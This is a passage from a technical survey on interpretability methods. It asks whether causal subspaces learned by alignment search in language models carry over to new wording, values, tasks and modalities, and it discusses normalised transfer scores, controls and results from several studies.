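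A severe change to the input can leave out a milder one. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) study additions and subtractions that Gemma4-12B-it reads either as text or as an image. Going from text to image changes almost everything about the input, but the answer is still a string of digits. They point out that the model's states might be alike in the two cases only because the model is about to write the same digit. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the output words as well or test for this effect separately.

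The more the prompts change, the harder it is for a fitted subspace to pass, so a pass is stronger evidence. A failure is weaker evidence, though, because the network is also more likely to do something different on those prompts. It makes sense to start with the mildest change that should break the subspace if a rival explanation is correct.

### Running the test

Once the change is settled, the researcher writes down the answer that the high-level model predicts after the swap for every new pair of base and source prompts. If the hypothesis doesn't predict an answer, the new prompts are outside its scope.

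The network must also still do the task. Juan and colleagues keep a sum only if the model outputs a whole number that is exactly right, and when they compare text with images, they keep only the sums the model gets right in both. Without this filter, a subspace could fail because the network can't read the picture. The filter also limits the conclusion to inputs the network handles well.

Next, the researcher freezes the subspace's directions, their number and the layer. Adjusting any of them to improve the score on the new prompts would be a second round of training. Juan and colleagues chose 22 directions, the smallest of three sizes that kept at least 90% of the accuracy of a 32-direction subspace when trained and tested within each condition. They did not use the scores for transfer between conditions to choose this number.

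Then the researcher has to find the right token. If the price is the twelfth token in the training prompt and the twentieth in the new one, the researcher learns little about the variable by patching token 12 in both. Juan and colleagues label tokens by their role ("first number", "equals sign") and use the last token of any number that splits into several. These labels don't work for pictures, where no single token corresponds to the first number. Only the last token before the answer has the same role in both formats, so they patch there, at layer 43 of 48.

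The drawback of this choice is that a state so close to the output is bound to contain a lot of information about the next digit. When Juan and colleagues removed the directions that the output layer uses to tell digits apart, the learned subspaces' accuracy on their own training conditions fell from between 0.70 and 0.87 to less than 0.01. Removing nine random directions instead left accuracy between 0.34 and 0.79. Nearly all of the immediate effect therefore passed through the digit directions, although the researchers later found that the remaining directions influence the digit after next.

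The base and source inputs for the patch should both come from the new context, while the projection P stays the one learned in the training context. If the source came from the training context, the patch would also carry over whatever the subspace encodes about the difference between contexts. The score would then measure whether the two contexts' values are interchangeable instead.

Finally, the researcher counts how many patches succeed. Juan and colleagues count a patch as successful only if the model then writes the whole target number unaided. This is stricter than checking only the first digit, or supplying the first digit and checking the second. They also repeat each search from three random starting points and test all nine combinations of old and new subspace. For the transfer from addition in text to addition in images, the normalised scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, so a single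 pair of searches could have given a score several hundredths too high or too low.

### Normalised transfer

Raw scores from different contexts are hard to compare because some contexts are harder to patch. Even with a subspace trained on the spot, Juan and colleagues reached 0.83 and 0.86 for the two operations in text, but only 0.75 and 0.69 in images. They therefore place the transferred score on a scale between a floor and a ceiling that both belong to the new context:

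normalised transfer = (transferred IIA − random-subspace IIA) / (IIA of a subspace trained in the new context − random-subspace IIA)

In an invented example, a subspace from the old context scores 0.70 on the new prompts, a random subspace scores 0.50, and a subspace trained on the new prompts scores 0.90. Normalised transfer is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5, so the old subspace achieves half the gain over a random subspace that training on the new prompts does. Dividing 0.70 by 0.90 would give 0.78, but that credits the old subspace with successes that a random one also has.

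The random subspace should have as many directions as the learned one, be scored on the same pairs, and lie among directions in which the model's states vary substantially. Each state has 3,840 numbers, and if most of the variation is confined to a much smaller part of that space, a fully random subspace would mostly miss it. Patching it would then change little, and the floor could be too low. Juan and colleagues draw their random subspace from the main directions of variation in the new context's own states.

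The formula is unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. If they are 0.50 and 0.55, a transferred score of 0.53 comes out as 0.6, even though it is only three percentage points above the floor. Sampling error matters even in the first example. Juan and colleagues use at most 128 test pairs when the model writes its answers freely. With 128 pairs, the 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12 if we treat the three scores as independent. The raw scores are therefore worth publishing next to the ratio.

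The ceiling may also be too high, because the subspace trained in the new context may be partly a task-specific fit. Suppose the network's real variable accounts for a score of 0.80 there, and the new search gains another 0.10 by fitting quirks of the prompts. A perfectly genuine subspace from the old context would then get (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75, and someone might mistake the missing quarter for a flaw in the subspace. Whole-state patching avoids this problem on tasks where it is a suitable ceiling. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the imported subspace steers the network better in the new context than the local one does.

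### Retraining, rotating and overlap

Papers report several other measurements that sound like direct transfer. The most common is to run the search again in the new context. A high score after retraining shows that some subspace there produces the right answers, but that subspace could be a second task-specific fit, and the score doesn't test the first subspace. Retraining supplies the ceiling in the formula and helps explain a failure, but it can't replace the frozen test.

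A second alternative is to fit a rotation between the two contexts' subspaces. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) learns such a rotation from some query concepts, tests it on others, and compares the result with random directions and with the subspace from the same context. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) finds that direct transfer between domains is inconsistent, then takes a similar approach, using 70% of the data for fitting and 30% for testing.

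Fitting a rotation involves far fewer adjustable numbers than searching for a new subspace. A rotation of 22 coordinates has 231, whereas choosing a 22-dimensional subspace of a 3,840-dimensional space involves about 84,000. But the rotated patch still writes into the subspace that the researcher trained in the new context, so its success shows that changes in one context correspond to changes in the other in an orderly way, not that the two share directions. Juan and colleagues report the two results separately. Between text and images, for the same operation, direct reuse recovered 53% of the effect and a fitted rotation with a change of scale recovered 91%. Random rotations recovered about 1% or less, which shows that the new context's subspace does not respond correctly to just any change of the right size.

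A third measurement, geometric overlap, requires no patching. It uses a set of perpendicular directions that spans each subspace. The overlap is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, divided by the dimension of the smaller subspace. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two random 22-dimensional subspaces of this model's states would score about 0.006.

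Overlap between subspaces doesn't account for which directions produce the patching effect. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share nine directions have an overlap of at least 0.9. If the variable lies entirely along the first subspace's tenth direction, and the second subspace lacks that direction, patching the second has no effect. Conversely, subspaces with lower overlap can produce much of the same effect. In text, the subspaces for addition and subtraction had an overlap of 0.45, yet reusing one operation's subspace for the other recovered 77% of the effect on average across text and images.

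### The best layer and position

Many papers score a subspace at every layer and token and report the best result. In a transfer test, this can hide a change in where the subspace scores best. Suppose a subspace scores 0.90 at layer 15 on the training prompts, but 0.55 at layer 15 and 0.85 at layer 20 on the new prompts. A table of best scores shows a drop from 0.90 to 0.85, which looks like near-perfect transfer. But the hypothesis that the network holds the variable at layer 15 has failed, and it has been replaced by a hypothesis about layer 20 based on the results from the new prompts.

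Picking the best of many scores also inflates the result. With 32 layers and 10 positions, there are 320 scores. If the subspace had no effect and its true success rate were 0.50 everywhere, the best of 320 independent scores on 128 pairs each would be around 0.63. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

Testing only a fixed location can miss the variable, because the model may process the input a few layers later in the new context. Juan and colleagues use layer 43 as a common reference for all four conditions, but note that the best layer varies. A good compromise is to report results for the original location first and then for the full grid. To claim that the variable has moved, a researcher can use half of the new pairs to find the new location and the other half to score it.

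### Controls

The floor in the formula rules out the possibility that any patch of that size would do. It doesn't rule out a wrong hypothesis whose subspace also transfers, a possibility that the price experiments left open. To test for this, researchers can borrow control tasks from work on probes (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). In a control task, each word type gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and the probe has to learn the labels. Because the labels are random, a good score reflects the probe's ability to memorise. The difference between the scores on the real task and the control task shows how much of the real result comes from the network.

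To build a control for a subspace, one could toss a coin for each price and train the search so that the patched network answers "yes" or "no" according to the source price's coin. The researcher then freezes the real and control subspaces and scores both under the new template. If the control transfers as well as the real one, the new template isn't a demanding test. This control can't be scored on prices that never occurred in the search, because they have no coin toss to define the right answer. To test new values, the control has to be a false variable that follows a rule, such as the rejected midpoint hypothesis in the price task.

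Checking that a subspace has no effect where it should have none is just as useful. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* trains separate subspaces for two uses of the same information, reporting it and reasoning with it, and looks for a double dissociation, in which each subspace affects only its own use. A simpler test for the price task would be to patch the price subspace with "Is Paris in France?" as the base and "Is Rome in Spain?" as the source. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", the subspace carries answers in general, and it might pass every test with new prices and new wording without holding any information about prices.

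The same paper reports only how much its learned subspace outperforms a random subspace and a baseline that crudely splices two states. Juan and colleagues add a task without arithmetic, in which the model repeats a number. The part of their subspace that doesn't affect the digit readout showed the same arrangement of numbers in this task as in the sums. Because copying a number also produces this form, transfer between addition and subtraction can show that both operations deliver their results in a shared form, but not that they compute them in the same way.

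## Do learned subspaces survive new wording, values and surrounding text?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues ran three direct-transfer tests on the subspaces they had found in Alpaca, the first large check of this kind. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if something costs between two amounts, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and no otherwise, then gives a price between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. Alpaca is 85% accurate when the range is between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide. The task is simple because the open models of the time could do very few tasks that involve an intermediate step.

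### Four algorithms for one task

Wu and colleagues compared four high-level models, all of which always give the right answer:

- The left-boundary model has one variable, which records whether the price is above the lower limit.
- The two-boundary model has a second variable as well, which records whether the price is below the upper limit.
- The midpoint model works out the middle of the range and says yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width. The variable is the midpoint.
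- The range model keeps the two limits together as one variable and checks the price against them in the last step.

Suppose the base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Both prices are outside their ranges, so both answers are no. If the left-boundary variable takes the source's value, the algorithm treats the base's price as above the lower limit, and the answer becomes yes because 1.50 is also below the upper limit. Swapping the midpoint or the range leaves the answer at no. Pairs like this one therefore help distinguish the hypotheses. A subspace that only copied the source's answer would give no, which is wrong under the left-boundary hypothesis.

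The researchers ran Boundless DAS at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Each search used 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. They repeated each search from three random starting points and kept the best result, which gave each hypothesis one score per layer and token. The highest scores were 0.90 for the left-boundary model, 0.86 for the two-boundary model, 0.72 for the range and 0.70 for the midpoint. The last two are only about 0.1 above their random-rotation floor.

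In the grids for the boundary models, high scores clustered around layer 10, just after the price, and in later layers at the final token. Scores at the tokens in between were much lower. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the comparison soon after reading the price and later copies the result to the final token. The grids for the midpoint and range models had middling scores almost everywhere.

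However, the search did not cover the tokens where the prompt states the limits. Alpaca could store the midpoint or the range there and retrieve it when processing the price. The low scores therefore count against these two hypotheses only at the tokens searched.

### Three changes to the prompt

The table lists the highest score in each grid. The last column shows the correlation between that grid and the original grid for the same hypothesis.

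| Prompts | Hypothesis | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Left boundary | 0.85 | 0.90 | – |
| Original | Two boundaries | 0.85 | 0.86 | – |
| One fixed range, used for a new search | Left boundary | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| A different fixed range | Left boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence in front | Two boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
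| "True" and "False" as answers | Two boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A correlation compares the pattern of the scores but not their level. It would still be 1 if every score in a grid fell by half, so the two columns have to be read together.

For the change of range, Wu and colleagues trained new subspaces instead of reusing those from their main experiment. They trained them on prompts that always had the range 5.49 to 8.49, froze them, and tested them on the range 2.51 to 5.51, where they scored 0.95. Two other kinds of subspace would have scored lower. A subspace that recorded whether the price was above 5.49, instead of above the lower limit, would be wrong about every source price between 2.51 and 5.49. If prices are spread evenly from 0.00 to 9.99, it would give the wrong answer on about 16% of pairs and could score at most 0.84. A subspace that copied the source's answer would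 agree with the left-boundary model on about 83% of pairs in the old range but only about 62% in the new one.

For the second change, the researchers put twenty short sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights", in front of the instruction, which moved every later token to a new position. The best score fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, and the pattern of scores across the grid stayed almost the same, so the subspaces did not depend on where in the prompt the price appeared.

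The third change replaced the answer words with "True" and "False". A subspace that only switched between "yes" and "no" would have scored close to 0. The best score was again 0.83, but this time the grid of scores changed. Its correlation with the original grid was 0.87, or 0.92 without the three highest layers at the final token. Scores fell there, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model combining the result of the comparison with the answer words shortly before the output. So some subspaces found on yes/no prompts transferred and others didn't, depending on their location. The highest score alone would not have revealed the failures.

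Wu and colleagues also scored the two-boundary subspaces separately on questions that Alpaca gets right and questions that it gets wrong. The best scores were 0.88 and 0.71, respectively. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism for both sets and narrowly misses the right answer on the second. But a patch that does nothing can also score well on the second set, because the model's original wrong answer counts as a success whenever the swap should reverse the correct answer. Without that patch's score for comparison, 0.71 is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

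### What the Alpaca scores leave open

With 1,000 test pairs, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the rise from 0.94 to 0.95 on the new range is noise, and the drops of 0.03 are barely large enough to notice. Taking the highest score in a grid also somewhat inflates both scores being compared. More importantly, Wu and colleagues report random-rotation scores only for the original prompts, so normalised transfer can't be calculated.

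Keeping the best of three searches is reasonable when the aim is to find a subspace, because we learn little about the network from a search that gets stuck. For a transfer test, the other two searches also matter. If all three had scored 0.86 on the original prompts but only one had transferred, that would show that the search often produces task-specific fits. The published results do not compare transfer across the three searches.

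The transfer tests also leave out the midpoint and range hypotheses. The researchers tested only the left-boundary model on the new range, and only the two-boundary model with the added sentences and the new answer words, so the results can't show whether transfer distinguishes right hypotheses from wrong ones within a trained network.

The range test could not have filled this gap, because when base and source have the same range, they also have the same midpoint. The swap should then change nothing, so a patch with no effect would pass. But the researchers could have tested both rejected hypotheses with the added sentences and with "True" and "False".

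None of the three tests rephrased the question itself. For that, the best evidence comes from a benchmark about facts.

### New names are harder than new sentences

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city, from its other attributes. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least 50 sentence templates for each category. The researchers used Llama2-7B and kept mostly entities and templates that it handles well, so its accuracy is between 94% and 97%.

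The patch replaces part of the state at the last token of the name. If the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo, swapping the continent should make the model answer "Asia". If the base asks what language people in Paris speak, the same swap should leave the answer as "French". Huang and colleagues call the success rate on the first task Cause and on the second Iso, and the main score is their average. Cause is closer than Iso to the IIA in the Alpaca experiments.

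The entity split trains the search on half of the names and tests it on new names in familiar templates. The context split trains it on half of the templates and tests it on familiar names in new templates. DAS has a main score of 56.5% on new names and 57.3% on new templates, compared with about 40% for whole-state patching. This suggests the two changes are about equally hard for a learned subspace.

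The results in the appendix of Huang and colleagues do not support this. Averaged over the five types of thing, Cause for DAS is 63.5% on new templates but only 47.7% on new names. Iso is higher on new names, at 65.2% compared with 51.1% on new templates, so the two differences nearly cancel in the main score. For the colour of an object, Cause is 67.8% on new templates and 28.7% on new names, while Iso differs by less than 8 points.

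Part of the difference may come from the size of the subspaces. For each attribute, the researchers chose the size with the best main score on a tuning set, from 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions. Larger subspaces generally have a higher Cause and a lower Iso. If the selected subspaces were smaller in the entity split, Cause would be lower there even if the network handled new names just as well.

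Even so, there are good reasons to expect new templates to be a milder change than new names. Llama2 processes text from left to right, so in "Paris is in the continent of", rewriting the words after "Paris" doesn't change the state at "Paris", which is the state the patch edits. It changes only how later tokens use that state. Huang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read attributes from the states. On new templates, nearly all the classifiers were right every time. On new names, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 49% for an object's colour and 8% for the year of a Nobel prize.

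The results for DAS vary in a similar way:

| Attribute | Cause, new templates | Cause, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Country of a city | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Past tense of a verb | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Definition of a verb | 36.5% | 12.0% |
| Year of a Nobel prize | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Many cities share a continent or country, so a search can learn directions that also work for cities it hasn't seen. The year a person won a prize is nearly arbitrary, so a subspace might encode the years for the laureates in the training set but not for anyone else. In that case, we would expect a low score on new names.

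The past tense does not fit this explanation, since nearly every verb has its own past-tense form. On new verbs, swapping the past-tense subspace left the other attributes unchanged only 11.9% of the time (its Iso score). The subspace evidently carries most of the verb's identity, and a model that processes "sing" as "walk" will output "walked". When Huang and colleagues used a version of DAS whose training also penalises changes to other attributes, Iso rose to 88.4% and Cause fell to 1.2%. The original subspace therefore passed the transfer test on new verbs at 92% without isolating the past tense, a failure that showed up in its Iso score.

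New city names did expose a poor fit in the early layers. Subspaces for a city's country, learned with the same modified version of DAS, had a low Cause score on unseen cities in those layers and a relatively high one from about layer 8. The early states probably still represent the particular name more than facts about the city. This result resembles the one on untrained Pythia models.

Huang and colleagues do not report how the subspaces score on familiar names in familiar templates. The benchmark therefore shows how well each subspace works after a change, but not how much the change lowered its score.

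### New sentences and names in a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues combine both changes in their benchmark's version of the task about who gave whom an object. They split 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four separate groups, one per part of the data, so even the ordinary public test uses sentences and names that never occurred in the search.

The high-level model for GPT-2 Small uses two variables, the name of the giver and the giver's position in the sentence, to predict the gap between the network's scores for the two possible names. DAS did better than the best choice of whole attention heads (components that move information between tokens), with a mean squared error of 2.08 rather than 2.82 for the name and 2.20 rather than 2.45 for the position. But an error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4, which is nearly as large as the 1.5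 change in the gap that reversing the name variable should produce. Some of this error comes from differences between sentences that the high-level model ignores, so the subspace isn't responsible for all of it.

The benchmark also has a private test set. Researchers upload their trained map together with code that picks out the tokens, and the organisers score it on data the researchers can't see, so the researchers can't adjust the subspace or the layer to suit the new prompts. The private results Mueller and colleagues published are for a different family of methods, which look for the parts of a network that matter for a task, so they aren't evidence about DAS.

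*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. Only one team entered the part about locating variables. It submitted two methods and made significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. A test on unseen names is especially useful for nonlinear maps, because in the Pythia experiments these maps scored perfectly on an untrained network until the names changed.

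### The choice of source can matter more than the wording

Changing the prompts can also mean changing how base and source prompts are paired. In Mueller and colleagues' addition task, half of the pairs differ in the carry but have matching tens digits and give the same ones digit. The other half are random pairs of sums.

In one matched pair, the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. Only the base has a carry, and removing it turns 92 into 82. But 82 is also the source's answer, so a subspace that only copies the tens digit of the answer passes too. On pairs like this, DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

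The random pairs distinguish between the two explanations. In the earlier example with 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, removing the carry gives 32, while copying the source's tens digit gives 72. Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" on random pairs and conclude that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer. They suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly.

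All the sums use the same range of numbers and the same six templates, so by the usual standard none of them are out of distribution. A researcher who had used only matched pairs could have frozen the subspace and tested it in a seventh template. It might well have passed, because the network needs the tens digit in any wording, and the researcher would have taken this as confirmation of the wrong variable. A useful transfer test needs new pairs on which the rival variables predict different answers, as well as new prompts.

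The benchmark's version of the city task also varies the source. Half of the sources are queries about an attribute, and half are ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without querying anything about it. For the country variable in Gemma-2 2B, scores were generally lower with the Wikipedia sentences, but the pattern across layers was similar, and DAS still found a signal in the middle layers. When the source is a query, its state may already contain an answer that the patch can copy. This is less likely with a Wikipedia sentence, so success with one is better evidence that the subspace carries a fact about the city.

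### Function vectors across templates

Related research on function vectors has tested changes of wording on a much larger scale. A function vector is the average of a model's states over prompts that include worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, minus the average over prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's state on a new prompt pushes the model towards doing the task.

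Unlike the subspaces that DAS learns, these vectors aren't optimised to produce particular answers, so they are less likely to depend on quirks of the training prompts. But a function vector represents a whole task, not a variable that takes different values on different inputs. The researcher adds the same vector to every prompt and swaps nothing in from a source input. Its transfer shows that the model can receive the instruction "give the opposite" in a form that doesn't depend on the wording, but it doesn't show that the model computes any particular intermediate value.

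*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) made vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". The paper tested the vector from each template on the other seven, which gives 56 directed pairs per task. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, nine tasks worked well enough to include. Three of them were slightly more accurate on new templates than on the original ones, and five lost less than 0.10 in accuracy. Accuracy for antonyms was 0.74 in both cases, and for past tenses it fell from 0.89 to 0.79. English-to-Spanish translation lost the most, falling from 0.83 to 0.66.

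These figures probably slightly overstate how well a frozen subspace would transfer. Nadaf reports the best accuracy across all layers and a range of strengths, so the best setting on a new template may differ from the best one on the old template. The accuracies also include tasks that the models can do without any vector. The average improvement over an unaided model was between 0.25 and 0.41, depending on the model.

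The best predictor of transfer was how well a vector worked on its own template, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 across the six models. The loss in Spanish came mostly from a few templates whose vectors were already weak. Whether the two templates had a similar style, such as two questions or two pieces of code, made no detectable difference. The angle between their vectors added little, explaining at most a further 1.1% of the variation in transfer once the task was known.

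If the same holds for DAS, a subspace that fails on new wording may have been a poor fit from the start. Researchers can check this by reporting the original and transferred scores of every search, including those that did badly. A failure by a subspace that scored 0.60 on its original prompts would then be much weaker evidence about the network than a failure by one that scored 0.90.

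## Do learned subspaces carry over to other tasks, languages and modalities?

A subspace that still works when a question is reworded may work only for that task, since rewording doesn't change the task. Several teams have run a stronger test, training a subspace on one task or type of input and patching it on another. They usually find that the subspace transfers partially, doing much better than a random one but not as well as one trained for the new setting.

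### Arithmetic in text and in images

Juan and colleagues trained a 22-dimensional subspace in Gemma4-12B-it for the result of a calculation in each of four conditions (addition and subtraction, in text and in images). They scored each frozen subspace in the other three conditions by normalised transfer, where 0 is the score of a random subspace and 1 is the score of a subspace trained in the new condition.

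Transfer between text and images averaged 0.46, well below the 0.77 for a change of operation alone. Individual pairs of conditions ranged from 0.23 to 0.69. Subspaces trained on images worked better in text (0.58) than subspaces trained on text did in images (0.33).

For addition, three runs of the same search on text found subspaces that transferred to images to different degrees, averaging 0.25, 0.31 and 0.35. These differences account for most of the spread across the nine pairings of text and image searches. The choice of image subspace affects only the ceiling, and it changed these figures by less than 0.02.

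Language models often represent numbers partly with periodic features, such as a pair of directions in which numbers go around a circle once every ten steps. Juan and colleagues found this kind of structure in both text and images, but in nearly unrelated directions. The overlap between the text and image directions for addition averaged 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never exceeded 0.1.

The weak overlap between the periodic directions for text and images is poor evidence that the model has separate number systems for them. The periodic directions for addition and subtraction also overlap only weakly, yet the learned subspaces transfer well between those tasks. The overlap is also poor evidence about the variable that patching changes, because periodic directions account for little of the patching effect in this model. The 11 directions of the learned subspace that best match them produced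 only 23% of its effect, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B.

A more serious worry is that reuse might work only because all four conditions share an output layer and every subspace contains the directions that select the next digit. Those directions account for nearly all of a patch's immediate effect, but patching them alone rarely makes the model write the whole number, which is the criterion for success here. For two-digit targets within a single condition, patching only the nine directions most closely tied to the digit readout produced the complete answer in 10% of cases, compared with 75% for all 22 directions.

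If two conditions shared only those nine directions, reuse should recover roughly 14% of the effect. For addition, where 99% of the sums have two digits, reuse recovered 30% from text to images and 60% from images to text. So some of the other 13 directions, which influence the second digit, probably work in both formats too.

The digit directions still explain part of the transfer. When the model only had to repeat a single digit, the subspace for addition in text also changed that digit as intended in 49% of cases, while random subspaces never did.

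To study the other 13 directions, the researchers fitted a rotation between conditions on 80 of the 100 possible results, then used it to match the remaining 20. They found the right match 76% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. But 13 random directions outside the digit readout reached 38%, so much of this shared arrangement is not specific to the learned subspaces.

### Paintings, beliefs and hypothetical situations

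*One mechanism for many mental spaces* tests a subspace for the variable that tracks which situation a question refers to. A prompt might describe a mug as red in reality and brown in a painting, and the patch should make the model name the painting's colour. Other prompts replace the painting with someone's belief, a past state or a hypothetical situation. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of situation and applied it unchanged to the others. In all three models, the subspace scored 1.00 on the type it was trained on.

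| Model | Transfer index | Range over three seeds | Score on other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.79–0.84 |

The transfer index measures where a score falls between that of a random eight-dimensional subspace (0.28 to 0.38) and that of the subspace on its own type. The researchers decided in advance that an index of 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, but for Qwen and Falcon3 some seeds fall below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred worst in all three models. Subspaces trained on the past also worked on the future, a type added later, scoring 0.81 to 0.90.

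Whether Qwen's index is above the line depends on which floor applies. In a separate test on Qwen, a patch along a single random direction produced the painting's colour 58% of the time. The paper calls this leakage, because the source state contains the colour and a large patch in any direction passes some of it on. One learned direction raised the rate to 88%, and four raised it to 100%. If 0.58 were also the floor for the transfer test, Qwen's index would be about 0.6, below the line. However, the two floors may not be comparable, because the paper describes the single-direction patch as "full-magnitude".

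All types of situation in these prompts also use the same four colour words. A subspace that represented "brown" rather than "the painting" would therefore transfer between types without representing situations. This is plausible in Qwen, where the researchers patch layer 34 of 36, after the attention heads that their analysis identifies as writing the colours to the output (layers 31 to 33). In Falcon3 they patch layer 13, well before the corresponding heads in layers 19 to 21, and the subspace still transfers. The Falcon3 subspace is therefore less likely to be a late output direction, but it could still be an earlier representation of the colour.

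A different source prompt can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the mug in the base prompt's painting is brown, and the source prompt describes a painting with a green mug. Swapping the situation should give "brown", because the model should now use the mug colour from the painting in the base prompt, while swapping the colour should give "green".

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* reports this control for paintings against reality. The model named the colour from its own prompt, and it named the source's colour in at most 13% of cases. A painting subspace also transferred to other wordings, such as "shows" and "depicts", with scores of at least 0.98 and no sign of the source's colour. But the paper does not report this control for transfer between types of situation, and its main claim depends on that transfer.

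The same paper also tests transfer between values that the text states and values that the model has to infer, this time in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The scores again run from 0 for a random subspace to 1 for full control.

| Situation | Stated to inferred | Inferred to stated |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hypothetical | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The researchers draw conclusions only from what the subspaces for stated and inferred values share, not from the asymmetry in transfer between them (0.33 versus 0.86). The asymmetry might mean that the subspace for inferred values contains the one for stated values, but in Mistral-Small-24B transfer was about equal in both directions.

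### English sentences with a displaced object

Linguists have long debated whether questions, relative clauses and similar constructions rely on one underlying mechanism. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is "who", which comes early and leaves a gap after the verb. The early phrase is called the filler. The sentence can end at "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

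In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Their variable is whether the sentence has a filler. Patching from a source with a filler into a base without one should make the model predict a full stop instead of "him". They trained a single direction at each layer and word position on six constructions and tested it on the seventh.

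They score the patch by log-odds instead of IIA:

score = log [p(base's word) / p(source's word)] before the patch + log [p(source's word) / p(base's word)] after it

If "him" is nine times as likely as the full stop before the patch, and the full stop is nine times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is 2 × log 9, or about 4.4. The score also registers changes that do not alter the answer. If the odds in favour of "him" fall from 1,000 to 1 to 2 to 1, the score is 6.2, although "him" is still more likely than the full stop.

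Transfer to the held-out construction depends strongly on where in the sentence the patch is applied. The following averages come from the researchers' regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They are the best scores across layers when the displaced phrase refers to a person in both the training and test sentences, or to a thing in both.

| Position of the patch | Constructions used in training | Held-out construction |
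|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Verb | 11.6 | 10.8 |

A new construction halves the score at the filler but makes no significant difference at the verb, just before the model predicts the next word. This pattern fits a model that detects different fillers in partly different ways and then converts them into a common prediction about how the sentence continues.

The transfer to held-out constructions would also fit a direction that simply favours full stops over pronouns. To test for this, Boguraev and colleagues applied their directions to sentences where the choice between a full stop and "him" depends on the type of verb, as in "the man ran" and "the man liked". Transfer to these sentences was significantly weaker than to the held-out constructions. This control is informative mainly at the verb, because at earlier positions the sentences don't differ in any way that bears on the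 next word, so a patch there carries no relevant information. A second control, on whether the verb should be "is" or "are", also showed much weaker transfer.

At the verb, replacing a person with a thing lowered the score on familiar constructions from 11.6 to 7.1, a much larger effect than changing the construction had. Boguraev and colleagues compare this with human language processing, where a sentence structure is easier to reuse when the words are similar. However, the switch also changes the word that competes with the full stop, usually from "him" to "it", so part of the drop may come from the output words rather than the representation of the filler.

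Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on single constructions. Rare constructions tended to benefit from directions trained on other constructions. Directions trained on common constructions tended to transfer well, though this trend was weak. The relative clause was an exception: it was the most common construction, but its directions transferred poorly. They attribute this to its grammatical differences from the others, but with only seven constructions, it is hard to separate the effects of frequency and similarity.

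In a follow-up, *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) used a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They expected directions trained on questions to transfer better than directions trained on topicalised sentences, such as "The author, the teacher liked", because questions are common and topicalised sentences are rare. Instead, the directions trained on topicalised sentences transferred better.

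| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalised sentences | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The difference between the two directions of transfer disappeared as the model trained further. Desai and Nair conclude that the model has a shared representation that is still sensitive to the particular construction and words. After only a million words of training, the best scores were about 0.8, so a single direction had little to fit in a nearly untrained network. Desai and Nair also warn that punctuation may affect their results, because a question ends with a question mark and a topicalised sentence with a full stop. A direction that favoured one mark would lose some of its effect on the other construction.

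Longer sentences are a harder test. Boguraev and colleagues took directions trained on sentences with one clause and applied them to sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked at the first few words, before any sign of a second clause. They lost most of their effect at "said" and then gradually recovered, with transfer again clearly above chance at "liked". The researchers still describe transfer across clauses as weak overall.

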